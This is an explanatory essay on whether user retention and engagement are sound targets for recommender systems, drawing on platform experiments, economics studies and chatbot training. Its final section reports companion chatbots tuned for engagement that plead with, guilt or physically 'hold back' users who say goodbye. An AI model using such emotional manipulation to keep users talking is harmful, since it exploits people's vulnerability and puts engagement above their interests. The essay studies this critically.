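| Sensitivity | | | | + |

Evidence for the positive link between engagement and retention comes from experiments that compare ranked feeds with unranked ones. People with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily activity in the long run and spend at least 10% more time on the platform.

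Engagement diverges from quality because a click records someone's immediate reaction. This is a small problem for jokes and pictures, which people can judge on sight, but a larger one for news. Honest publishers choose the most clickable headline that is true, but dishonest ones also consider false headlines, so the most clickable headlines are false more often than the average headline. Readers learn to be sceptical, but many still click because an intriguing headline might be true. Their disappointment builds up over weeks, which is why demoting clickbait usually raises retention.

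Sensitive content attracts engagement, but it doesn't disappoint people in the same way, and users often report liking it. The table lists its relationship with retentiveness as zero, though Cunningham also writes that demoting such content often lowers retention, which would suggest a positive relationship. Platforms demote it anyway, partly on principle and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press.

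Much of the evidence that engagement and quality are negatively related comes from posts that people saw. A ranking model that penalizes poor quality shows people a poor post only if it is very engaging, so quality and engagement would look negatively related among the posts shown even if they were unrelated across all posts. Cunningham raises this problem about a leaked Facebook analysis. Staff from other platforms also reported negative relationships at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and they thought the evidence was often good enough to rule out this explanation.

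With numbers in place of signs, the model shows how a company that cares about retention should rank. Let e be an item's predicted engagement and q its quality, both in standard deviations. Let ρₑ and ρ_q be their correlations with retentiveness, and γ their correlation with each other. The best prediction of retentiveness has the form ae + bq, with weights that reproduce the two known correlations:

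a + γb = ρₑ and γa + b = ρ_q

Solving these together gives Cunningham's formula:

a = (ρₑ − γρ_q)/(1 − γ²)

b = (ρ_q − γρₑ)/(1 − γ²)

Suppose the correlations are 0.3 between engagement and retentiveness, 0.2 between quality and retentiveness, and −0.3 between engagement and quality. Then a = (0.3 + 0.06)/0.91 ≈ 0.40 and b = (0.2 + 0.09)/0.91 ≈ 0.32. Both weights are larger than the raw correlations because more engaging items tend to be lower in quality, so each raw correlation understates that signal's own contribution.

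A clickbait post with an engagement of 2 and a quality of −2 has a combined score of 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. A useful post with an engagement of 1 and a quality of 0.5 scores 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56 and ranks above it, though ranking by engagement alone would reverse the order. The selection formula predicts that the top 1% of items ranked by engagement alone will average 0.80 on retentiveness and −0.80 on quality. The combined score has a correlation of 0.427 with retentiveness and 0.468 with quality, so its top 1% average 1.14 on retentiveness and 1.25 on quality. A company that cared only about retention would therefore have a strong reason to remove clickbait.

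Selecting items for retention would not penalize a harm that doesn't drive people away. Suppose the harm is lost sleep, and it has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement and none with quality. Suppose also that among items with the same engagement and quality, the more harmful ones bring people back equally well. The best prediction of how well an item brings people back then gives harm a weight of zero. But the top 1% of items by that prediction are still 0.74 standard deviations more harmful than average, because engaging items tend to be harmful and engagement has a positive weight.

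In this example, a penalty of 0.12 on harm would bring that average back to zero and lower average retentiveness only from 1.14 to 1.09. But a company would have to measure harm to apply the penalty, and retention tests alone would give it no reason to do so. If harmful items also brought people back more often, as some sensitive content seems to, they would do better in retention tests, and the penalty would reduce retentiveness more.

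These correlations are invented, and the model treats all users alike and each item as independent of the items around it. But its main prediction doesn't depend on the exact numbers. As companies measure retention over longer periods, they should get better at removing content that disappoints people, but not at removing harms that people put up with.

### What longer tests found

Facebook once kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. The most important terms were those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures, seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A team that judged the quality terms by a one-month test would have removed them and eventually lost activity.

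In 2012, YouTube changed the target of its recommendations from clicks to watch time. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it explained to video makers that its recommendations had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as one result. The new system favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next. Views dropped by 20% at once, according to Goodrow, while total watch time rose immediately. YouTube later made the same change to search and again reported "less clicking, more watching".

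The change clearly helped the tennis fan, who no longer had to click through several misleading videos to find the match. The evidence that it made people happier overall is weaker. YouTube inferred this from the extra viewing, so it was using watch time both as the target and as evidence that the target was good. Business Insider reports that watch time kept growing by 50% a year, but YouTube was growing quickly anyway.

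Video makers soon responded to the new target. Some shortened their videos so that a larger share of viewers would finish them, and others padded theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic would work. By 2019, according to Fortune (2019), its executives were talking about rewarding videos partly by a rubric for responsibility, and the company wouldn't disclose whether it had stopped using watch time as a target.

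Goodrow concedes that "not all watchtime is equal". He writes that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or a recipe on YouTube. Using watch time corrected for misleading thumbnails, because viewers abandon those videos within seconds, but a late-night session like his still counts in full. YouTube later added survey answers to its signals to address this.

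A fault in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. Bing's leaders had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so these short-run gains made the fault look like a great success.

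To find a better measure, the Microsoft team split the total into three parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

Suppose 1,000 people each use Bing ten times a month and search twice each time, for a total of 20,000 searches. A fault that raises searches per session to 2.2 raises the total to 22,000. If frustrated users later come only nine times a month, the total falls to 19,800 (1,000 × 9 × 2.2), less than before the fault. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that experiments should aim to raise sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. They wanted fewer searches per session, as long as people found what they were looking for and hadn't given up.

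The team reasoned that people would eventually leave a worse search engine, but the experiment didn't measure this. The reasoning is sound for search, because a person arrives with a question, knows fairly soon whether they have an answer, and can easily try a competitor. A social feed has no question to answer, so a person may return because the last visit went well or because they are bored. Measuring the number of sessions protected Bing's users from bad results, but it also led Facebook to weaken its demotion of posts that users considered bad for the world.

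Facebook's longest published test of notifications gives the most encouraging result for retention as a target. *Notifications: why less is more* (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023) describes an experiment in which some users received only a few notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first, but the team suspected that satisfied users would come back more over time and kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended up higher than among people who received the normal number, and users were also more satisfied. A company acting for purely commercial reasons would have rejected the change after two weeks but adopted it after a year.

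A company has to be willing to wait that long, and its everyday systems still use quicker signals. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists predictions of how likely a person is to open the app after a notification and how likely they are to want the notification. The second prediction is based partly on how many notifications of that type the person has tapped before.

In 2020, academic researchers and Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds. Over the next three months, these users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham notes that the researchers didn't report the effect on daily active users, so the published results cover time spent but not retention. An earlier Facebook test found a drop of only 3% after ten days, but the figure was still falling when the test ended.

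The chronological feeds were not obviously better for people. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and the share of political news by 40%. This is consistent with the negative relationship between engagement and quality, because Facebook's normal feed ranks by engagement and also demotes poor sources, and the switch removed both. But removing engagement ranking without replacing it can make a feed worse.

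Cunningham and colleagues report that experiments of this kind typically moved broad measures of people's attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Time spent changed a great deal, which is some evidence that time spent and attitudes are only loosely connected, at least over a few months. However, many of the attitude questions concerned politics rather than how people's lives were going.

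These experiments are old, and companies have since replaced most of the systems involved. But the first penalty on quickly abandoned Pins, which Pinterest's engineers described in 2026, also reduced retention after a delay. Such reversals are still the exception, as participants agreed at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues summarize.

In the quality, notification and Pinterest cases, longer measurement revealed a problem because people eventually responded to it by using the product less. None of the experiments measured harms that leave usage unchanged, and tracking usage for longer could not detect them.

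### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain assumptions, there is no limit to how bad the result of optimizing a proxy can get, a question Goodhart's law doesn't address. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that this problem closely resembles economists' models of incentives, such as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with one measured task and one unmeasured task.

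Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use content recommendation as an example. The designer values advertising revenue A, the quality of engagement B, the diversity of content C and the wellbeing of the community D, and total value is U = A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention, so the four can't all be high at once:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the platform starts with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7. This uses all the available attention and gives U = 16. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the machine's objective is A + B. By the time all four attributes equal 5, the objective has risen from 2 to 10 and U has risen from 16 to 20, its highest possible value. But the objective can still rise, so the machine continues until A = B = 7.07 and C = D = 0. The objective and U are then both 14.1, which leaves U lower than at the start.

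Two theorems generalize the example. In the first, if the optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because the machine could use any amount above that to raise the attributes it counts. In the second, which is the main theorem, full optimization of an incomplete objective will bring total value to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

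The main theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The designer always prefers more of every attribute, and the limit on resources applies to every attribute.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any given standard. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this.
- The machine eventually raises its objective as far as it can go.
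- The objective never changes.

The result seems to conflict with the normal model, in which a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 kept helping however hard the selection became. But the normal model selects from a fixed pool of items, so choosing an engaging one doesn't make the others worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, raising A and B uses up attention that C and D need. A ranking model that chooses among yesterday's posts is closer to the fixed pool. Over several years, video makers and product teams change what is in the pool, and trade-offs become more important. Users may change too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes shifted with what an algorithm recommended, and found that further optimization could become harmful even in that simple setting. Tests on old data would have missed this, because old data doesn't show how tastes would shift in response to new recommendations.

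The theorem is a poor guide to how much harm a retention target does today. It describes where optimization ends, not how soon value starts to fall, and platforms that work for months to raise usage by 0.1% may be nowhere near that point. A retention target also partly reflects wellbeing. When Chloe deletes the sleep app in annoyance, the retention rate falls, so the company has some reason to look after people like her. The theorem applies more directly to the parts of wellbeing that don't affect whether people return.

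Companies also change their objectives, as YouTube did in 2012. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can be enough to avoid the loss. At each update, the designer should target the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. In the example, an attribute at level s provides 1/(2s) of extra value per unit of the attention limit. Revenue at level 1 provides 0.5 and community wellbeing at level 7 provides about 0.07, so the designer should target revenue first. Once every attribute has reached 5, they all provide 0.1, and the designer should stop. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. Another solution is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute its objective leaves out, which makes every gain in the objective a real gain. Both are hard to put into practice because they require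 tracking attributes that nobody was measuring.

These corrections protect what the designer values, so a company that wanted only revenue could follow the updating procedure perfectly and never find a reason to include wellbeing in the objective.

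## Does coming back show that a person is well served?

A company that wants only revenue may still serve its users well, provided that people keep using only products that are good for them. This is a form of revealed preference, the inference from what people choose to what they want. Applied to retention, the argument has three premises:

1. People can leave freely.
2. They return only when they expect to benefit.
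3. Their expectations are roughly right.

If all three are true, the people who return are benefiting, and a rise in the retention rate means the product is serving more people well.

Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument to the Los Angeles jury when Meta's own lawyer questioned him. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), he said people assume Meta gains from taking up as much of their attention as possible. But he asked, if they felt they were having a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" He added that people who don't feel safe in one community eventually join another.

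*Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes a weaker version from the same day: "if something is valuable, people will do it more". That could be true even if people also do more of some things that are not valuable. The question about bad experiences is the stronger argument because it implies that people stop using what is bad for them. Zuckerberg also conceded that people may use something more than they want to, but said he didn't think this was good for Meta in the long term, so in his view overuse eventually drives users away.

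Engineers often assume that people who keep using a service are well served by it. *NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts what a viewer might want after the current video, such as part two of a story, and inserts it into the feed. In a several-week test on a platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw rose by 0.51%. The paper reports both results under the heading "User Satisfaction and Content Discovery", although neither measures satisfaction. Viewers may well have been more satisfied, since someone who has watched part one often wants part two, and negative feedback did not rise significantly. But watch time could also have risen if the system had kept people watching stories that never ended.

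Even if all three premises are true, a return shows only that a product is worth something to a person, not how much. Suppose an app is worth $10 a month to 60 of the 100 people who try it and −$1 to the other 40, who leave. A redesign makes it worth $5 to the first group and $1 to the second. Everyone now stays, so retention rises from 60% to 100%, but the total monthly benefit falls from $600 to $340.

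### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person can delete a social media account in a few minutes, but what they lose depends on who else stays. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this with more than 1,000 US college students.

The researchers asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They explained that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it to a student only if the student's answers implied they would accept it. This gives students a reason to answer honestly, because someone who names too high a figure may miss a payment they would have liked, and someone who names too low a figure may have to quit for less than the app is worth to them.

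The students then answered the same question for two other situations. In one, the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to deactivate, and some presumably would. In the other, all the participants at the university would deactivate together.

| Average value to a current user of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
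| Compared with leaving when some others do | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative values mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave, including themselves.

The first and last rows together show how much worse off other people's use makes someone who stays away. For the average TikTok user, being the only one to leave is $55 worse than staying, and staying is $24 worse than everyone leaving, so being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than nobody having it. A student who opens the app every day is making a sensible choice, given what everyone else is doing, and may still wish the app would disappear from campus. The retention rate reflects the $55 loss from leaving alone but not the $24 gain from everyone leaving.

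Retention also leaves out people who never joined. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay something to have it switched off on their campus, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that both platforms make students better off by the standard economic measure, but worse off once that measure includes the effects on people who stay away.

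The researchers also asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. For comparison, the study included a maps app, which people use whether or not their friends do. Only 5% of students would have preferred a world without it.

This is strong evidence against the premise of free exit, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Although 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, removing it would have taken away something many other students liked. The answers also changed with the question. When users were asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, the share who rejected it fell to 33% for TikTok but rose to 57% for Instagram. Perhaps a month without TikTok on campus sounds more appealing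 than losing it for good, but that wouldn't explain the Instagram answers. College students may also worry more than older people about what their friends are doing. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time away from social media together, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea.

If the finding is broadly right, a company can raise retention by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X doesn't show them full threads. They also suggest that notifications may steer people towards whatever they would most fear missing. If such a feature raised retention in an A/B test, the result would look the same as one from a real improvement.

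### Two selves and one feed

The second premise, that people return when they expect to benefit, assumes that each person has a single set of preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl to be kind, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

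In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one feed, which shows items one at a time. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Each item also takes up time the person could have spent on something else, which is worth W. The impulsive self cares only about the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self so strongly that the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides.

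A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, which adds p/(1 − p) items that cost time and give the reflective self nothing. So

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each, so a visit with no impulsive scrolling is worth 10. The table shows what happens as the company makes the feed harder to put down and changes nothing else.

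| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 92% | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

Time spent almost triples while the value of the visit falls by 90%. At 92%, a visit would be worth −1.5. The reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, foresees this and quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed that people spend the most time on is worth exactly nothing to them. In the company's logs, engagement would climb steadily until the heaviest users suddenly left.

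The problem arises even though the model assumes that the platform sincerely wants to make people happy. The platform can see only how long people stay, and time spent can also rise for good reasons. Suppose that, starting from the first row, the company finds more material that people really want, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Visits double in length from five items to ten, and their value doubles to 20. If p rises to 83% instead, visits also double to ten items, so time spent is the same, but their value halves to 5.

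Time spent can mislead even when nobody scrolls on impulse, because a feed may take longer than necessary to give people what they came for. The paper gives the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

Retention is a better signal than time spent in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use a platform as well as how long they stay. Suppose people differ in how much else they have to do, so that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If the company raises p from 0% to 83%, everyone still visits, but the average value of a visit falls from 10 to 5. If it then raises p to 91%, visits grow from ten items to fifteen, but half the users stop coming. A company that tracked only the length of visits would count this second change as an improvement, while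 one that tracked retention would reverse it. But tracking retention would not reveal the harm from the first change, because retention stays at 100% while the average value of a visit halves.

The second premise is therefore true in this model, since nobody opens the app without expecting to gain from it, but the company can't infer from it whether they gain 10 or almost nothing. The model also makes two debatable assumptions. The first is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The pleasure of idle scrolling may count too, and Ben's regret the next morning may be no better a guide to his interests than his enjoyment the night before. The second is that the reflective self knows exactly how easily the feed will hook it.

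### How well people judge their own use

The problem is worse without the second assumption. Suppose someone expects an item to hook them 80% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. They open the app expecting to view nine items, for a net value of 6, but stay for 24, for a net value of −9. If they never correct their estimate, they will keep coming back to something that harms them.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports evidence that people are "partially unaware" of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. The economists ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A later account, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), describes the two treatments they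 tried.

In one experiment, researchers paid people for three weeks to use certain apps less, at $2.50 for each hour they cut. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Habits are not necessarily bad, since someone may read the news every morning out of habit and be glad of it.

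The other treatment tested self-control more directly. It let people set daily limits, starting the next day, that blocked an app once they reached them. People didn't have to use the feature and weren't paid to, but 89% did, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. A person with no self-control problem would have no reason to pay for it, because they could stop using an app without it.

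The economists then fitted a mathematical model of habit and temptation to these results and calculated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The 31% depends on the model, whereas the 16% is a measured effect. It makes sense that the measured effect is smaller, because people can set generous limits or none at all.

The averages hide large differences between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 for 13%. In the initial survey, about 42% of people didn't want to change their phone use, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Most thought their phones made their lives better, but 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

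The study recruited people through Facebook advertisements and took place early in the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. Allcott and colleagues report that the estimate rises when they adjust the sample to resemble the US population. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so a company that only offered the feature would probably see a smaller effect, as Meta did with Take a Break.

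People can overuse something and still benefit from it. The economists estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American social media users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform provides its American users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. By that comparison, the loss from overuse is smaller than the value users get. However, standard estimates of this value assume that everyone else keeps using the platform, and the campus experiment suggests that they can show a benefit where there is a net loss.

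The 31% is also a share of time, not of visits. Without self-control problems, Ben might still open the sleep app every night but close it after ten minutes. His watch time would fall, while his retention would stay the same. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence against using engagement to measure benefit than against using retention.

### What happened when people stopped

A direct way to test whether a product benefits people is to take it away from some of them at random. If it was improving their lives, they should feel worse without it.

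In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and other economists recruited about 2,700 Facebook users. They randomly assigned those who would quit for roughly $100 or less either to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections or to carry on as usual. People who deactivated scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing. A larger study before the 2020 election included about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. One group stayed off for six weeks and the other for only the first week. Allcott and colleagues reported that the extra five weeks raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

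Cutting down had similar effects in the experiment with payments and limits. The payments raised overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and 0.05 would move them to the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues note that 0.09 is still roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy, which take much more effort than deleting an app.

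On average, participants felt slightly better when they stopped using social media. That effect is too small to support the claim that social media makes the average adult miserable, but it also counts against the claim that people return because it improves their wellbeing. The evidence has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had quit, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. The 2018 study's comparison excluded the people who valued Facebook most, because they wanted more than $100 to stop using it. The treatments lasted weeks, while people use these apps for years. An average near zero could also result from large benefits for some people and serious harm to others.

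All these participants also left while nearly everyone they knew stayed. If the campus study is right, they were still missing out, and their gains would have been larger if everyone had left together.

People may feel slightly better without an app and still want tens of dollars to give it up. Some of them may misjudge how they will feel, which would count against the third premise. They may also want things that questions about mood don't measure. In the 2018 study, people who left Facebook knew less about current news. Someone might reasonably accept a little more distraction to keep up with the news, or with a cousin abroad.

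In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), an audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and other researchers surveyed about 800 users on individual tweets rather than the whole platform. They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each user with the newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets. But the ranked political tweets contained more anger and more hostility towards the other side, and users did not prefer them to the political tweets in the chronological feed.

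The audit therefore supports the revealed-preference argument for most tweets and contradicts it for political ones. Anger is a plausible reason for the difference, as people may reply to a post because it infuriates them. The audit is only indirect evidence about retention, because the researchers measured what people said they wanted to see, not whether they came back. Someone who dislikes the political tweets may return for the rest of the feed.

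### People who leave satisfied

Quitting a product that solves a problem once doesn't show that a person was badly served. Patients stop seeing a therapist when they recover or when they lose hope. People delete a dating app after they meet a partner or after months without a reply. A therapist usually knows why a patient has stopped, because they can plan the last session together. Visit logs alone don't show whether someone deleted a sleep app because they were sleeping well or because they gave up.

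Job sites have the same difficulty. Wantedly Visit, run by a company in Tokyo, recently ran an experiment to lower its quit rate. The site shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates. Recruiters can message the ones they like, and a reply makes a match. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) explain in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* that the old ranking multiplied the predicted chance that a recruiter would write to a candidate by the predicted chance that the candidate would reply. This produced many matches but gave most of the attention to candidates who were already popular. Candidates with very few matches were much more likely to stop using the site.

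The new ranking helped candidates who had received fewer than three messages recently. If their predicted chance of a match was high enough, it added a bonus to their score:

bonus = βγⁿ

Here β is the size of the full bonus, n is the number of times the candidate has already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists, and γ is a fraction that shrinks the bonus with each appearance. If γ were 0.9, a candidate who had appeared ten times would get about a third of the full bonus.

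The test ran for four weeks from November 10, 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. Recruiters in each group were shown about 20,000 candidates, many of whom were shown to both groups. Candidates' odds of quitting were 4.3% lower with the new ranking. If 30% would otherwise have quit, that would mean a fall to about 29%. But if the ranking had no effect, luck would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. Ute and colleagues call the result statistically inconclusive. Matches rose by 5.4%, which could also have been luck.

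Ute and colleagues counted a candidate as having quit if the person had used the site in the four weeks before the test but didn't log in during it. Someone who found a job in early November and no longer needed the site therefore counted as a loss, as did someone who gave up looking. A candidate who logged in every night, got nowhere and grew desperate counted as a success.

The four-week test also missed some departures. Candidates presumably have to log in to answer a recruiter, so someone who got a job through that conversation and never returned would still count as retained. They would count as having quit only in the following four weeks. A longer test would catch more of these departures and make a ranking that got people hired look worse. In Facebook's tests of quality and notifications, by contrast, the extra time revealed a benefit.

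Total retention can fall even when a service gets better for its users. Suppose that of 1,000 job seekers on a site, 100 find work through it and leave, 200 give up and leave, and 700 stay. After the site improves, 200 find work, 150 give up and 650 stay. Twice as many people have found jobs and fewer have given up, but retention has fallen from 70% to 65%.

Nothing suggests that Wantedly wanted to keep anyone unemployed. Sending more messages to neglected candidates probably helps them, and the site has a commercial reason to produce hires because it earns its money from companies that recruit. A dating app that charges its members has less commercial reason to help them succeed. Ute and colleagues cite dating platform data from Kishimoto and other researchers, in which members with few matches were also more likely to quit. More matches might keep members on the platform without making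 them happier, since a match only starts a conversation, and a steady supply of disappointing matches might keep people subscribed for longest.

A job site could often tell whether people who stop logging in found work or gave up, by asking them or by asking recruiters whom they hired. It could then count as losses only those who gave up.

### The case for trusting people's choices

One advantage of retention as a target is that it falls when a product repeatedly disappoints people, as platforms found with clickbait. Zou and colleagues surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about recommendations that looked appealing but turned out to be unwanted. Many described wasted time and frustration, and said they used the service less as a result. In logs from shopping and video platforms, people who had more of these experiences also became less active. Their test on the video platform raised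 retention by treating such videos differently, which suggests that the link is at least partly causal. In these cases, pursuing retention would also have spared users some irritation.

Retention also counts everyone's decisions equally and doesn't require anyone at the company to decide what a good life looks like, which they could easily get wrong. An engineer who thinks celebrity gossip is worthless might remove the one thing a tired nurse enjoys at the end of a shift. Whether the nurse comes back is a better guide to what she wants than the engineer's opinion.

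Zuckerberg made this argument about beauty filters on Instagram. Experts Meta had hired told the company that the filters contributed to body-image problems among girls. According to Michigan Public, Zuckerberg called removing them "paternalistic". Meta eventually banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It let people create and use other filters but did not recommend them. This policy makes some sense for adults, because those who want a filter can find one and the company doesn't push it on anyone else. The case for it is much weaker for children, whose judgement about their own interests is in doubt.

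The charge of paternalism is weaker when people ask for the restriction themselves. In the experiment with daily limits, 89% of participants chose to restrict their own future use. A company that helped them keep to those limits would be respecting their choice. Testing ways around the limits would override it, even if people clicked willingly every time. When a person's choices conflict, a platform that ranks content has to choose which to act on, and training only on what people do in the moment favours their impulsive choices.

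The collective trap is harder to solve through individual choice, because no student alone can bring about the outcome the average student wants. A ban would, but it would also take the platforms away from the many students who value them. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions make sense for adults. They prefer narrower measures, such as limits on features that mainly make life worse for people who don't use the platforms.

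How strongly coming back suggests that a person is well served depends on the product. People who use a maps app know within minutes whether it got them to the right place, and they can switch without losing touch with anyone, so their continued use is good evidence that the app serves them well. The evidence is weaker for a feed that people check because their friends do, or that they keep scrolling after they have had enough. On a job site, some of the people who were served best never come back, because they have found a job.

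## Chatbots trained and selected on user response

A chatbot can resemble any of these products. Asking one to convert a recipe to metric units is like using a maps app, because the person soon finds out whether the answer was right. Talking to one until two in the morning is more like scrolling a feed. Someone who uses one to practise for job interviews may stop once they get the job. The company's servers record all three uses as visits.

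The company has different ways to win another visit, though, because a chatbot writes what it shows, while a feed picks from posts and videos that other people made.

### Writing replies instead of choosing them

A ranking model can only choose from the items in its pool, so if no available video would keep Ben awake past midnight, the feed can't show him one. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead writes its own text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible replies of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest include every compliment, cliffhanger and reproach that a person could fit into about 75 words. Training can make any of these more likely, including ones that nobody at the company thought of.

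A chatbot's wording can also depend on the person. A feed personalizes which video someone sees, but the video is the same for everyone, so a reviewer who watches it knows what users saw. A chatbot's reply may appear only once, in a private conversation, after the user has described their marriage or debts.

As with a feed, user response can shape a chatbot both in training and in A/B tests between finished models. In training, reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded replies more likely. A/B tests can't change what a model writes, but developers can use them to choose a model for a result that was not part of the reward, such as how many people came back the next day.

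### Companion apps

Chai, an app where people talk to invented characters, openly tuned its chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model trained on automatic labels from users' behaviour, such as whether a person kept talking after a reply. For each user message, the language model drafted several replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

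Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts leaves the language model unchanged but can greatly alter what users read. Suppose 5% of drafts include a plea for the user to stay, and the reward model always scores those drafts highest. With four drafts per reply, the chance that at least one includes a plea is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%, so users see such pleas almost four times as often as they would without selection. With sixteen drafts, the chance is 56%.

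Irvine and colleagues tested the method on groups of 10,000 new users. Average conversation length grew by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%. By comparison, Kuaishou's RLUR raised next-day retention by 0.053%. But Kuaishou was improving a mature system, while Chai started from GPT-J, a small model by today's standards. Many of Chai's users may have stayed just because the replies made more sense. The paper measured engagement by conversation length, which doesn't distinguish a better companion from one that is harder to leave.

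A chatbot's reply to a user who is trying to leave is easier to interpret. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined such replies on six popular companion apps. A language model posed as users, chatting for a while and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental health, gave no manipulative replies.

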